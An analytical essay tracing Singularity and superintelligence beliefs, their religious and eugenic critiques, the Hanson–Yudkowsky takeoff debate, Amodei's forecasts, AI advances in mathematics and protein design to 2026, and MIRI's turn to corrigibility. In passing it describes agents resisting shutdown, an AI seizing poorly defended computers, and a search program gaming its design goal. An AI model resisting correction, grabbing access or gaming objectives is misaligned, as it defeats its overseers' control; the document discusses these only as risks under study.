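Horgan opened his article by admitting that he was 54, had a bad knee and would love to believe the Singularity was near. Kurzweil told people he followed an anti-ageing regimen so that he could "live long enough to live forever". Yudkowsky's early writing also suggests longing, as when he hoped that his grandparents would survive until apotheosis.

Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer who runs the website Idle Words, developed this criticism in *Superintelligence*, a 2016 talk in Zagreb. He set out six premises behind the fear of superintelligence, including that the brain is ordinary matter, that minds far better than ours are possible, and that an AI would want to improve itself. He argued that the belief lets atheists enjoy the comforts of faith, because they imagine building a god instead of starting with one. The science journalist Adam Becker made a similar argument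 about technology billionaires in his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*. He thought their plans for AI and space settlement appealed to them partly by promising an escape from death and other human limits.

Quotations alone cannot show that longing causes belief in the Singularity. If it does, people with a stronger fear of death or a greater need for meaning would be more likely to believe than others who know as much about computers, and forecasts would lean towards what the forecaster wants. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested one version of this in 2012, using 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. If forecasters hoped AI would save them, their dates should have tended to fall just before the end of their own expected lifetimes. They found no such pattern, but many forecasters put human-level AI 15 to 25 years from the time they were writing.

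Yudkowsky's views are also hard to explain as simple wishful thinking. In 1998 he was willing to let superintelligences kill him and everyone he loved if something greater came of it. A wish to survive can't explain that. A wish for meaning might, but a motive that explains both hoping to live forever and accepting extinction could explain almost any belief. When Horgan asked him about immortality in the 2016 interview *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he answered that literal immortality "seems hard". He wanted to live one more day and expected to want the same the next day, but he couldn't imagine himself a trillion years in the future.

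Even if longing fully explained the belief, the forecast could still be true. A reader of *Amor Mundi*, a blog by the rhetorician Dale Carrico, pointed out in 2007 that people take homeopathic remedies and antibiotics for the same reason, although only antibiotics work. Yudkowsky criticized Horgan for "trying to forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people". He compared this with disbelieving in goblins in the closet because the belief is childish, instead of opening the closet to look.

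Yudkowsky gave an example of what looking at the facts would involve. Suppose an AI improves itself by some amount, and that improvement lets it find another *k* times as large. If the first gain is 10 points and *k* is 0.5, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and the total never exceeds 20. If *k* stays at 1.1, fifty rounds add more than 11,000 points. The value of *k* depends on facts about algorithms, not on how much the people interested in the question want to live forever.

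The believers' motive still matters to anyone who relies on their judgement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that you give the forecast a 10% chance and then learn that a group of clever people accept it. If such people are five times as likely to accept a true forecast as a false one, your estimate should rise to about 36%. If their desire for it to come true reduces that ratio to 1.2, your estimate should rise to only about 12%. Evidence of that desire can therefore remove most of the support their endorsement gives the forecast, but it is no reason to go below 10%.

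Longing may also affect which arguments people look for and how soon they stop checking them. Cegłowski recommended an "outside" view for this reason. If strangers in robes present a case for joining them in which you can find no flaw, you may still reasonably trust your experience of cults and refuse. This advice is sensible for someone with little time and no way to check the argument, but less useful to a government or a research institute, which has the resources to examine it.

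Commenters on Amor Mundi argued over whether the community could check itself. One complained that "cultism" made impartial analysis impossible, and cited a definition of a cult as a group whose leader nobody may challenge. He also recalled a member of the SL4 mailing list who claimed to have "almost destroyed the world last Christmas" while trying to program an AI, and said nobody on the list had found this outrageous. The reader who had compared homeopathy with antibiotics agreed that an amateur had almost no chance of building such a machine. But he saw no single leader among Kurzweil, Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Goertzel and the rest, who regularly criticised one another.

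The objections to the Sysop support him on this point, since SL4 members attacked the idea openly and Yudkowsky withdrew it. But most of the people in these disputes believed that superintelligence was possible and very important, so they could correct one another's designs more easily than they could correct that shared belief.

### The shape of an end-time story

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the most careful comparison with religious texts. *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008) identified three main elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypses: alienation from the present world, desire for a new heavenly one, and purified bodies in which to live there. Geraci found all three in popular books on robotics by writers who felt trapped by their bodies and looked forward to immortality in a virtual world.

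Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, took Moravec and Kurzweil as his main examples. They believed progress would inevitably produce superintelligent machines, much as ancient authors believed God had already fixed the end of history. Kurzweil himself called his work a "spiritual quest" and wrote of the need for a new religion. Geraci thought such promises deserved study for their influence on the public, "whether or not they are plausible".

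Yudkowsky's writings match this pattern only in part, and the match becomes weaker after 2002.

| | Jewish and Christian apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil | Yudkowsky in 2000 | Yudkowsky after 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is wrong now | Evil makes good people suffer | Bodies limit the mind and die | Death, poverty, tyranny | The same, and AI may kill everyone |
| What brings the change | God | Technological evolution | A superintelligence that people build | A superintelligence that people build |
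| How certain a good end is | God has ordained it | Inevitable | Possible, but never a promise | Unlikely without hard work |
| The new world | A kingdom free of evil | A virtual world of immortal minds | Endless growth for everyone | Whatever a wiser humanity would want |
| New bodies | Glorified and angelic | Software | Perhaps software | A matter of choice |

A critic would also have to compare these texts with secular warnings and political programmes to show that the likeness is more than coincidence. The reader on Amor Mundi noted that people could make similar comparisons with socialism or environmentalism, which also describe a corrupt present and a better future. Almost any movement that wants to change the world shares that much with a religion. The Singularity literature also includes immortality, new bodies and a mind of godlike power, which are more distinctive of religion.

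Geraci also compared the West with Japan, looking for evidence that Western hopes for AI came from religion. In Shinto, objects as well as people can have spiritual power, and priests once performed rituals to welcome new robots into factories. The Japanese writers he discussed were at ease with robots and did not hope to escape the body through them. This makes it plausible that Western religion shaped Western hopes for AI, although two cultures are too few to establish a cause. Geraci also found that most robotics research had nothing to do with these hopes. Many researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec had worked, told him they had never discussed such hopes.

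Singularitarians had answered this charge before most of these critics wrote. *The Singularitarian Principles* defined the Singularity as a natural, non-mystical event that people would bring about through technology. This is a real difference from religion, because a natural event leaves evidence and can fail to happen. Kurzweil replied to his critics with data on the growth of computing power, and said they wrongly expected progress to continue in a straight line. But the appeal to natural causes does not remove the likeness that Geraci described, because a forecast can rely on natural causes and still take its plot from scripture.

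An apocalyptic plot doesn't by itself show whether a forecast is sound, as Cegłowski's own opening example illustrates. In 1945 American physicists asked whether the first atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere by starting a self-sustaining fusion reaction among nitrogen nuclei. They settled the question by calculation, because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody has comparable laws for intelligence, and that is a better reason to doubt forecasts about AI than their apocalyptic theme.

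Yudkowsky also differs from Kurzweil in expecting disaster. He told Horgan that good outcomes would require hard work, and that it was false to tell people they were heading for "great and wonderful times" by default. His pessimism counts against the charge that he invented a religion for comfort, because people who do that do not usually conclude that what they believe in will probably kill them and their children.

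End-time stories do include disaster, however. The Social Science Research Council's *The AI Apocalypse* compares the fear of superintelligence with Gog and Magog, the enemies whose attack precedes the coming of the Messiah in Jewish tradition. In such stories the catastrophe is a trial that leads to redemption, and the faithful can count on that ending. Yudkowsky offered no such assurance. In his account, a failed superintelligence kills everybody, including those who warned of it, and nothing good follows.

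His later position is closer to the biblical story of Jonah, who warned the people of Nineveh that God would destroy their city. They changed their ways and God spared them. Conditional warnings like this are also common outside religion, as when an engineer reports that a dam will burst unless somebody repairs it. The large reward remains from the older pattern, since Yudkowsky still believed that a successful superintelligence could give people vastly longer and better lives.

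The warnings have since spread to people who build AI. Gilman (2026), in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, saying that he and his colleagues earnestly believe AI could kill everyone. Hubinger put the chance of extinction this decade above 10%. Gilman agreed with a critic who thought the number had come from nowhere. His guest Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, refused to believe in the heaven or the hell. Asking what Hubinger's number is based on tests the forecast directly, unlike comparing it to hell.

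Kahn (2026), in *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*, read Elon Musk's optimistic forecast that "Money won't matter in 2036" as a religious vision, like the lion lying down with the lamb. Kahn also saw no particular reason to think AI would abolish the economy. That objection would have been enough without the religious comparison, and because Musk gave a date, anyone can check his prediction in 2036.

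### Effort drawn from present problems

The complaint about neglected problems is about what people do, so the best evidence would be records of how they spend their money and working time. A critic would have to show that supporters of the Singularity would otherwise have worked on malaria or climate change, and that this work would have done more good. Horgan offered no such evidence in his closing passage. Geraci listed several writers who shared the concern, but concluded that the effect on movements for social justice and the environment "remains to be seen".

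Yudkowsky accepted that all MIRI's work might have been a waste. In one possible world he described, superintelligence never arrives or turns out to be harmless, and the money should have bought mosquito nets. In another, people work hard to save children from malaria, and an AI kills those children when they have grown up. He thought the second world more probable. He was right that the size of the waste depends on the size of the danger, but his answer leaves open whether MIRI's research reduced that danger, which was the main question in Karnofsky's criticism.

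Carrico's complaint was about politics as well as money. He called the community's language "superlative" because it turned reasonable aims, such as longer healthy lives, into absolutes, such as immortality or the end of scarcity. According to the reader's summary on Amor Mundi, Carrico also thought that enthusiasts for nanotechnology neglected the political decisions that would determine who benefited. The reader largely agreed, and accepted that literal immortality was radically unlikely. These criticisms apply well to the Sysop scenario, in which a machine decides how wealth is distributed without a prior vote.

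Another commenter feared that talk of existential risk invited fanaticism. He quoted the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who said in 1959 that if being mistaken would be utterly disastrous, you should act only on what is probably true. Russell's example was burning heretics, which might be right if the theology were completely true but is terrible if the theology contains any error. The reader answered that this rule would also forbid donating to cancer research, because one person's money will almost certainly not produce a cure.

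That answer is wrong about the rule, because a donation that achieves nothing is not a disaster. Russell's rule gives little reason to oppose AI safety research, but it is a strong argument against launching an all-powerful machine based on a theory that may be wrong, as Yudkowsky had been prepared to do until 2002.

More recent critics have claimed that the dream diverts far more than donations. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping outlooks: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Their 2024 paper is mainly about eugenics rather than religion, and argues that the drive to build artificial general intelligence grew out of the Anglo-American eugenics movement and its wish to perfect humanity. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page from Gebru's research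 institute, DAIR, introduces the paper by mocking company leaders who promise utopia "any day now" for seven trillion dollars.

If the dream motivates that investment, Horgan's complaint has become much more serious since 2008. But technology companies also invest in AI because they expect to sell it. To separate the two motives, a critic would need to show that investors without utopian beliefs spent less on similar opportunities. The link with eugenics is a reason to ask whose idea of a perfect human being the builders have in mind. Like the link with religion, though, it does not establish whether a machine can reach the builders' goal or what would happen next.

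The label also covers people who want opposite things. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres describes a shared vision of abundance, immortality and trillions of people among the stars, with superintelligence as the shortest route. Torres counts Yudkowsky among the believers, although he has called for a halt to advanced AI and for military strikes on data centres if necessary. Torres traces the fear of extinction to the same hope, since extinction would also destroy the utopia. That describes Bostrom's 2003 argument quite well. But many people would fear extinction without any hope of reaching the stars, simply because they don't want to die.

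In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan agreed that the acronym could help outsiders see where certain ideas came from. But Brennan objected that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the beliefs as if they held them all, when an effective altruist may worry about AI and reject transhumanism. Torres kept using the label in *AI Safety, Explained* (2026), which attributes the publicity around a researcher's resignation from Anthropic to an apparently coordinated effort by "TESCREAL folks".

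O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, focused on power instead. He accused the industry's "prophets" of telling the public that godlike AI is inevitable and that only they can make it safe. Anyone who believes both claims has little reason to ask whether elected governments should decide. Hibbard had raised the same problem with the Institute in 2003, without any comparison to religion.

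### Stephen Cave's humbler utopianism

Some critics of grand visions want to keep the idea of utopia. In September 2026 the Cambridge philosopher Stephen Cave, who had written a book on how the wish to live forever shapes civilisations, argued in *Principles for a New Utopianism* that averting an apocalypse is not enough, and that people must decide which changes they want from artificial general intelligence (Cave, 2026). Drawing on the twentieth century, when several attempts to build a perfect society ended in mass murder, he proposed a more modest, pragmatic utopianism of "humility and hope".

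Cave wanted AI to help create the conditions in which people can flourish. This resembles Yudkowsky's Nice Place to Live of 2004, except that Cave addressed people as they are now rather than their extrapolated selves. Cave's version lacks the certainty that made Kurzweil's forecasts look like prophecy, and needs no single moment of salvation. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had expressed a similar distaste for prophets of AI in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024).

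Cave's essay appeared on the website of the DeepMind Institute, which belongs to Google DeepMind, a leading AI developer. A company that hopes to sell AI gains from hopeful accounts of it, so readers have some reason for caution here too, though the motive is commercial rather than spiritual. As with the older visions, the publisher's motive does not make Cave wrong. His proposal will depend on whether the people he calls "we" get any say in what such companies build.

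## Could intelligence alone deliver so much so fast? The claims and the record to 2026

Even a machine with perfect values would need to turn its ideas into medicines, factories and spacecraft to cure ageing or share out the Solar System. All the early visions of success assumed that a mind far above the human level would gain this power, and most assumed it would do so quickly. Both assumptions are about science and engineering, so people can compare them with what AI has done since.

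### From protein folding to nanotechnology

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky based the claim on biology, writing that "the cognitive capability to crack the protein folding problem suffices" for nanotechnology. This would take as long as the shortest turnaround between a laboratory that makes custom DNA and one that turns DNA into protein. Companies already sold both services in 2001.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Cells use proteins as motors, pumps and scissors. A chain of 100 amino acids, with 20 kinds available at each position, has 20^100, or about 10^130, possible sequences. Nobody could make and test them all, so a designer has to predict which ones will be useful. A superintelligence that could make such predictions might order proteins that work as tiny tools, and use them to build stronger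 and more precise machines.

The route requires an AI to predict a protein's shape from its sequence, then design new proteins that do a chosen job, combine many of them into a machine that builds things atom by atom, and have that machine copy itself until there are enough copies to matter. Yudkowsky's word "suffices" implies that an AI able to predict shapes could do the rest with little delay.

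In 2020 AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them. Nanotechnology did not follow, which counts against Yudkowsky's sentence if it is read literally. But he was writing about a general mind that could use the same ability for design, and AlphaFold was built for a single task.

If somebody had a machine that could copy itself every hour, as Drexler's proposed factories would, fifty doublings would turn one gram into more than a billion tonnes in about two days. Energy would probably run short first. If each kilogram took 100 megajoules to make, roughly as much as plastic does, the last doubling would use about as much energy in an hour as the world uses in a month.

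The harder step is building the first machine, because the chance of failure grows with each added part. If a machine has 1,000 different parts, each must work with a probability of 99.93% to give an even chance that all of them work at the first attempt. A designer who can test the parts separately can manage with a much lower probability. If nine designs in ten work, about 1,100 tests will produce all 1,000 parts.

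But testing means waiting for laboratory results, and faster thinking does not make bacteria grow faster. A greater intelligence could still save time by learning more from each round of design and testing, and so needing fewer rounds. If each round takes two weeks, fifty take nearly two years and five take ten weeks. Yudkowsky's forecast depends on how many rounds a superintelligence would need, but he gave no estimate.

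He had thought carefully about how fast a program could improve itself. For one that normally made 1,000 improvements a day, he proposed a counter that would call the programmers and shut the program down if it made 50,000 within 24 hours. The program should check the counter after every improvement, because "a lot can happen in an hour". That reasoning suits software, which an AI can rewrite and test inside the computer, but it is a poor guide to how long work with proteins takes.

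Yudkowsky also doubted that an AI would need nanotechnology. He thought a mind above the human level would itself be "enormous power", because people may be overlooking obvious ways to do things. He compared the step from human to slightly more than human with the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*. The comparison is better evidence that the change would be large than that it would be fast, because *Homo sapiens* spent most of its history hunting and gathering before it built a city. An AI might gain wealth or influence by intelligence alone, but to cure ageing it would still have to change people's cells.

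### Hanson's thousands of small insights

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about speed in late 2008. Hanson asked readers to imagine themselves as investors in UberTool, an invented company whose tools improve one another. It plans to keep its improvements secret until it can "take over the world". He asked what would convince them the plan had even a tiny chance of working. By his count, no more than three such bursts of mutual improvement in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

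His real example was Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer who understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. His team used its own inventions to make further ones, as UberTool would. The team never came close to dominating anything, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s.

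Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better if he had travelled forward in time to see modern software. He argued that most tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as a few key ideas, and that these insights usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools.

On this view, an early start may be worth little. Suppose a technology improves through 1,000 small insights, each making it 0.5% better. Together they make it about 146 times as good (1.005^1000), but a team that finds twenty of them before anyone else is only about 10% ahead.

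Yudkowsky asked in reply how Engelbart's case differed from earlier successful takeovers, such as the rise of the human brain. His main answer was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next piece of work. An engineer with a mouse edits faster but designs the next tool with the same brain, whereas an AI that improves its own design makes the next improvement with a better mind. Hanson was not sure he understood the term, and he did not see why AIs would build up a greater advantage than teams of people with tools.

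Engelbart's failure is good evidence that a clever team with an early start can fall far short of a takeover, but weaker evidence about a team whose members become more intelligent as they work. An AI might also supply its own community, since its owner can copy it. A million copies, each thinking ten times as fast as a person, would do as much thinking as ten million people. But they would probably share blind spots, and they would still need outside users to learn how a tool performs in ordinary life.

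Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed more about what lets one competitor pull away from the rest. Hanson listed factors such as a design that depends on a few crucial choices, which widens the gap, and information that leaks to rivals, which narrows it. He thought leaks and shared standards explained why farming and industry produced less lopsided results than the origin of life, when one form apparently eliminated every other. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added other factors, including the possibility that an AI would seize poorly defended computers on the internet and then defend them against other AIs.

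### Amodei's compressed century

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei estimated how fast AI could improve human life. He has worked in biology and neuroscience. He is also chief executive of Anthropic, which sells AI, so he knows the technology unusually well and has a financial interest in people expecting a lot from it.

Amodei asked what would happen in the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrived. He defined powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and able to direct laboratory equipment. He described millions of copies, each working at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed, as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

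He did not expect such an AI to transform the world within days, because it would have to build hardware and run experiments. He wrote that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". But he thought it equally implausible that better minds would add very little. He borrowed from economics the idea of marginal returns, meaning how much you gain from a little more of one thing while everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Similarly, a researcher waiting for an experiment to finish may gain little from extra intelligence.

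In biology, Amodei saw several causes of delay. Experiments can take days or weeks on cells, months on animals and years on people. The data are often poor, because thousands of other processes obscure the one a scientist wants to measure. The body is so complicated that it is hard to change one part predictably. Regulation also slows clinical trials, and he considered some of it unnecessary. He expected AI to get around many of these obstacles over time, for example by replacing some animal experiments with tests on cells, though it could never get around the laws of physics.

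His central forecast was that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. He reasoned that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, accounts for more than half of all progress in biology. He thought many more talented researchers could raise that rate at least tenfold. The same few people often make several such discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

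These examples may make discovery look easier than it is. CRISPR seems obvious in hindsight, but a researcher in 1990 would have had to pick it out from many curiosities that led nowhere. People who make several discoveries may also have better laboratories and more money than their rivals. Amodei's evidence suggests that biologists miss opportunities, but it gives little basis for his tenfold figure.

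The forecast also depends on how many discoveries have to wait for earlier ones. Suppose fifty discoveries each require a year of experiments. If they are independent, an AI with enough laboratories can make them all in one year. If they form ten chains of five, they take five years. If each depends on the one before, they take fifty years, however intelligent the AI is. Amodei believed that many discoveries, perhaps most, were independent. He was open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of a hundred years in one, because researchers must repeat some experiments to learn things that nobody can deduce.

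Amodei expected clinical trials to become shorter because the drugs would be better. Most trials are large because most drugs barely work. By a common rule of thumb, a trial needs about 16/*d*² patients in each group, where *d* is the drug's effect divided by the normal variation between patients. An effect of 0.1 requires 1,600 patients per group, and an effect of 1 requires 16. Amodei noted that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and thought two months would have been enough.

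Even a highly effective treatment needs a large trial to reveal rare side effects. A trial needs about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of including at least one case of a side effect that harms one patient in 1,000. Treatments for ageing are also hard to test quickly, because their full benefit takes decades to appear. Amodei hoped that better animal experiments or simulations would predict the results sooner, but researchers would first have to check those predictions against real patients.

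Amodei explained why he and Anthropic seldom talked about such benefits. He thought market forces would bring many of them anyway, whereas people's choices could greatly change the risks. He also worried that AI companies sound like propagandists when they praise their own technology. He wrote that talk of uploaded minds and space travel made discussions of AI seem unreal, like science fiction, and brought in unstated assumptions about what kind of future people should want. He did not say that these technologies were impossible.

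Amodei's own forecast is nearly as radical as those he disliked. He hoped that today's children would grow up to think of disease as we think of scurvy or bubonic plague, and might with luck live as long as they wanted. Yudkowsky promised much of this in 2000, but Amodei's forecast is easier to test because he names the obstacles and sets a time limit.

Amodei's ten-year limit starts only when powerful AI arrives. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, in January 2026, he repeated his definition of such AI unchanged and wrote that it might be only one or two years away, or considerably further. The ten years had therefore not begun, so progress in 2026 can test his account of the obstacles but not yet his forecast.

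### Mathematics without a laboratory

AI has advanced fastest in mathematics, where research requires no cells, animals or patients. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, puts a tight limit on how far the number of primes up to a given value can differ from a simple estimate. In August 2026, after an Anthropic model made progress on a related problem, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* described the hypothesis as "no closer to being solved" than a week earlier. Anthropic agreed that its model had been unable to resolve it.

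In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, called this "an incredible accomplishment to say the least". On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Both problems carried a million-dollar prize. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

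He wrote the 17-million-line proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. On the day of the release, Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that all 175,187 parts had compiled without errors. One independent checker processed the full proof in less than 28 minutes. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and the proof were correct.

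Fast checking explains much of the fast progress. An AI can try an argument, learn within minutes that a step fails, and try another. *Creating Friendly AI* mentions a sceptic's scenario in which an AI asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis turns the whole Solar System into a computer, killing everybody, but the actual proof did not require computing on that scale.

Human understanding has not kept up with the proof. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". People can trust a mathematical proof they don't understand if they trust the program that checked it, but nobody has a program that can certify in half an hour that a plan to cure cancer will work.

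These events also bear on the argument between Hanson and Yudkowsky. The proof builds on Mathlib, a library of formal mathematics with many contributors, much as Hanson would have expected. Rivals also stayed close to one another. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that on the day Alpöge released the proof, he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's. But Williams thought the proof's 17 million lines probably exceeded all the Lean code people had ever written. If so, one mathematician with an AI had produced more Lean code than the whole community, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected.

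### Proteins, patients and the queue for testing

AI has also become much better at designing proteins, but laboratory tests are still needed to determine which designs work. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* announced that general-purpose models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code. In the first experiment, GPT-6.2 designed small proteins meant to bind (stick) to five target proteins. Many drugs work by binding to a target. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and selected which designs to test.

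According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, 35 of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory (10.9%) bound their targets. Each of the five targets had at least one success. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, reported a rate of 19%, but the figures come from separate experiments and are only roughly comparable.

The models did better when they started from proteins that already worked. They redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new sequences bound. When they redesigned fragments of five antibody drugs, 179 of 272 still bound their targets. 凤凰网 reports that on a computer test of design, an unreleased OpenAI model succeeded 43.7% of the time and the specialised model RFdiffusion 27.8%, so general models may soon overtake RFdiffusion in the laboratory too.

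An 11% success rate is high enough to find a drug by testing candidates, but far too low to build a molecular machine without tests. If each design has an independent 10.9% chance of binding, a laboratory that tests twenty has about a 90% chance of finding at least one that works. If a machine needed ten such parts, the chance that all ten worked at the first attempt would be about one in four billion. If the builder could test each part separately, getting all ten would take about 92 attempts on average. Besides binding, each part would have to move or join with other parts.

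The computing stage of protein design has become much shorter. Biohub, a research organisation, reported that scientists used its ESMFold2 model to search for proteins that bind to five targets important in cancer and immunology, and that the search took days instead of several months. The scientists still had to make and test the proteins.

The later stages of drug development take longer still. In the United States the whole process typically lasts ten to fifteen years, according to heise online's article on an AI model for biology, *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind*. Suppose a drug takes four years to find and eight to test and approve. An AI that found it instantly would cut the total from twelve years to eight, making the process only one and a half times as fast. To make it ten times as fast, AI would have to shorten the testing as well.

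Insilico Medicine used AI to help find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, but still had to test it in patients like any other drug. This does not refute Amodei's view that a drug might need only about a year in all, because he was thinking of drugs with very large effects and a stronger AI than the one that helped find rentosertib.

The same difficulty can arise in any experimental science. If AI helps scientists think of hypotheses faster but not test them faster, testing becomes the bottleneck and laboratories build up a backlog of untested ideas.

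Extra ideas can be useful even as the backlog grows, if AI can also pick out the best ones. Suppose a laboratory can test ten ideas a month and one of them succeeds. If AI increases the monthly supply from ten ideas to twenty, the laboratory still tests ten and the backlog grows by ten. But if AI also picks out the best ten, and three of those succeed, the laboratory makes three times as many discoveries with the same equipment. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) similarly argues that even where physical experiments limit the pace, AI can improve the design of the next experiment by comparing earlier results with rival hypotheses.

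### What a superintelligence might skip

By the end of 2026, AI had removed much of the delay in work that computers can check, but much less in work that needs cells or patients. This supports Amodei's list of obstacles. It is also evidence against the idea that solving protein folding would lead to nanotechnology within one laboratory turnaround, at least for AIs like those of 2026.

A superintelligence might need far fewer experiments. Much of today's testing makes up for bad predictions, so a mind that could raise the success rate of protein designs from 11% to 99.9% would avoid most of it. Such an improvement may not take decades. In mathematics, Scientific American's "no closer to being solved" was out of date in about three months. Amodei's forecast is limited to AIs somewhat better than the best scientists. He expected them to help build still better ones, but thought the effect would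 be smaller than many people imagine because the returns to intelligence diminish. Yudkowsky expected the improvement to continue far beyond that level.

No amount of intelligence can replace a measurement when the existing evidence fits several answers. If two theories of ageing explain all the known data equally well and recommend opposite treatments, even a perfect reasoner has to run an experiment to choose between them. Nobody knows how often a superintelligence would face this problem, because nobody knows how much unused information the scientific literature already contains. Yudkowsky's confidence and his critics' doubts both depend partly on guesses about that amount.

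Some of the delays come from rules people have chosen. Doctors ask for consent and regulators require trials because they do not trust a new treatment until they have seen it work. A Friendly AI might respect those rules, and would then have to wait for patients too. The Sysop would have avoided the delay by acting before asking for consent.

A slower superintelligence could still bring about most of what the visions described, but for fewer of the people alive at the start. If it took fifty years to defeat ageing and disease, about 2.7 billion people would die in the meantime, at the rate of 150,000 deaths a day that Yudkowsky quoted in 2000. His hope that his grandparents would live until apotheosis required a fast result, though his hope for endless growth in later generations did not.

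Slow medical trials also offer little protection against a hostile AI. A doctor needs to know that a treatment is safe for nearly everyone who takes it, but someone who wants to cause harm can use unreliable methods and has no reason to wait for approval. The evidence from biology therefore casts more doubt on rapid cures than on rapid catastrophe.

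## From utopia to survival: how the measure of success changed

The visions of apotheosis and the Sysop began with a superintelligence that already had good goals. From 2014 the Institute, now called MIRI, focused on how to build such a machine, and it gradually lowered its hopes for what the first one would do. By 2025 it was asking governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

### The research agenda of 2014

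*Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set three challenges for MIRI's researchers: how to create an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how to specify beneficial goals, and how to make the agent help its programmers correct it, since the first version was bound to contain mistakes. Four of the paper's six research topics concerned reliability, which matters equally whether or not the agent's goals are beneficial.

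The agenda does not describe a good future. It uses "flourishing humans" as an example of a goal stated in everyday words, and Soares and Fallenstein explained why even a much simpler goal would be hard to give to a machine. Suppose you want to score an AI by how much diamond exists after it has acted. You can define diamond as carbon atoms in a certain arrangement, but the AI's model of the world may describe quantum physics and contain nothing labelled "atom". Somebody has to work out which parts of the model correspond to carbon, and nobody had a general method for this. Until programmers could specify diamond, a detailed account of human flourishing would have been of little use to them.

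Soares and Fallenstein also thought testing was not enough. They cited an experiment in which a search program was meant to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. Instead, it turned part of the circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A superintelligence might find much stranger shortcuts, so they wanted no one to rely on a design without a theory of why it would behave well.

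But people would not have to solve everything in advance. An early smarter-than-human system could help design safer successors if people could trust its research. Soares and Fallenstein therefore prioritized what developers would need to build a minimal reliable system.

### A first machine with one job

Yudkowsky developed a similar idea on Arbital over the next two years. He proposed that the first powerful AI should carry out a limited task chosen by its operators rather than decide what the future ought to contain. One of his examples was to put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate and then stop. This would require extraordinary biotechnology but no knowledge of what makes a life worth living.

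Yudkowsky advised leaving coherent extrapolated volition to a project's second AI. The first would have a much smaller role than the Transition Guide. It would do just enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI, and people could then take their time over the larger choices.

An error about human values does less damage if the machine does one job and stops. But its makers must be able to stop it. An agent with almost any goal resists being switched off, for the same reason that the AI in the car factory resists a new colour. MIRI called the willingness to accept correction "corrigibility". Limiting the task made corrigibility more important and an understanding of human values less so.

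### The threshold in "AGI Ruin"

By June 2022 Yudkowsky no longer expected anyone to manage even the limited task in time. *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) listed some forty reasons why artificial general intelligence would probably kill everyone. He wrote at the start that he would accept a powerful AI that completed one decisive piece of engineering with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

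About eight billion people were alive at the time, so an AI with a 49% chance of killing everyone would meet Yudkowsky's threshold, even though its expected death toll would be about 3.9 billion. He said that lower risks and fewer deaths would be "a nice luxury".

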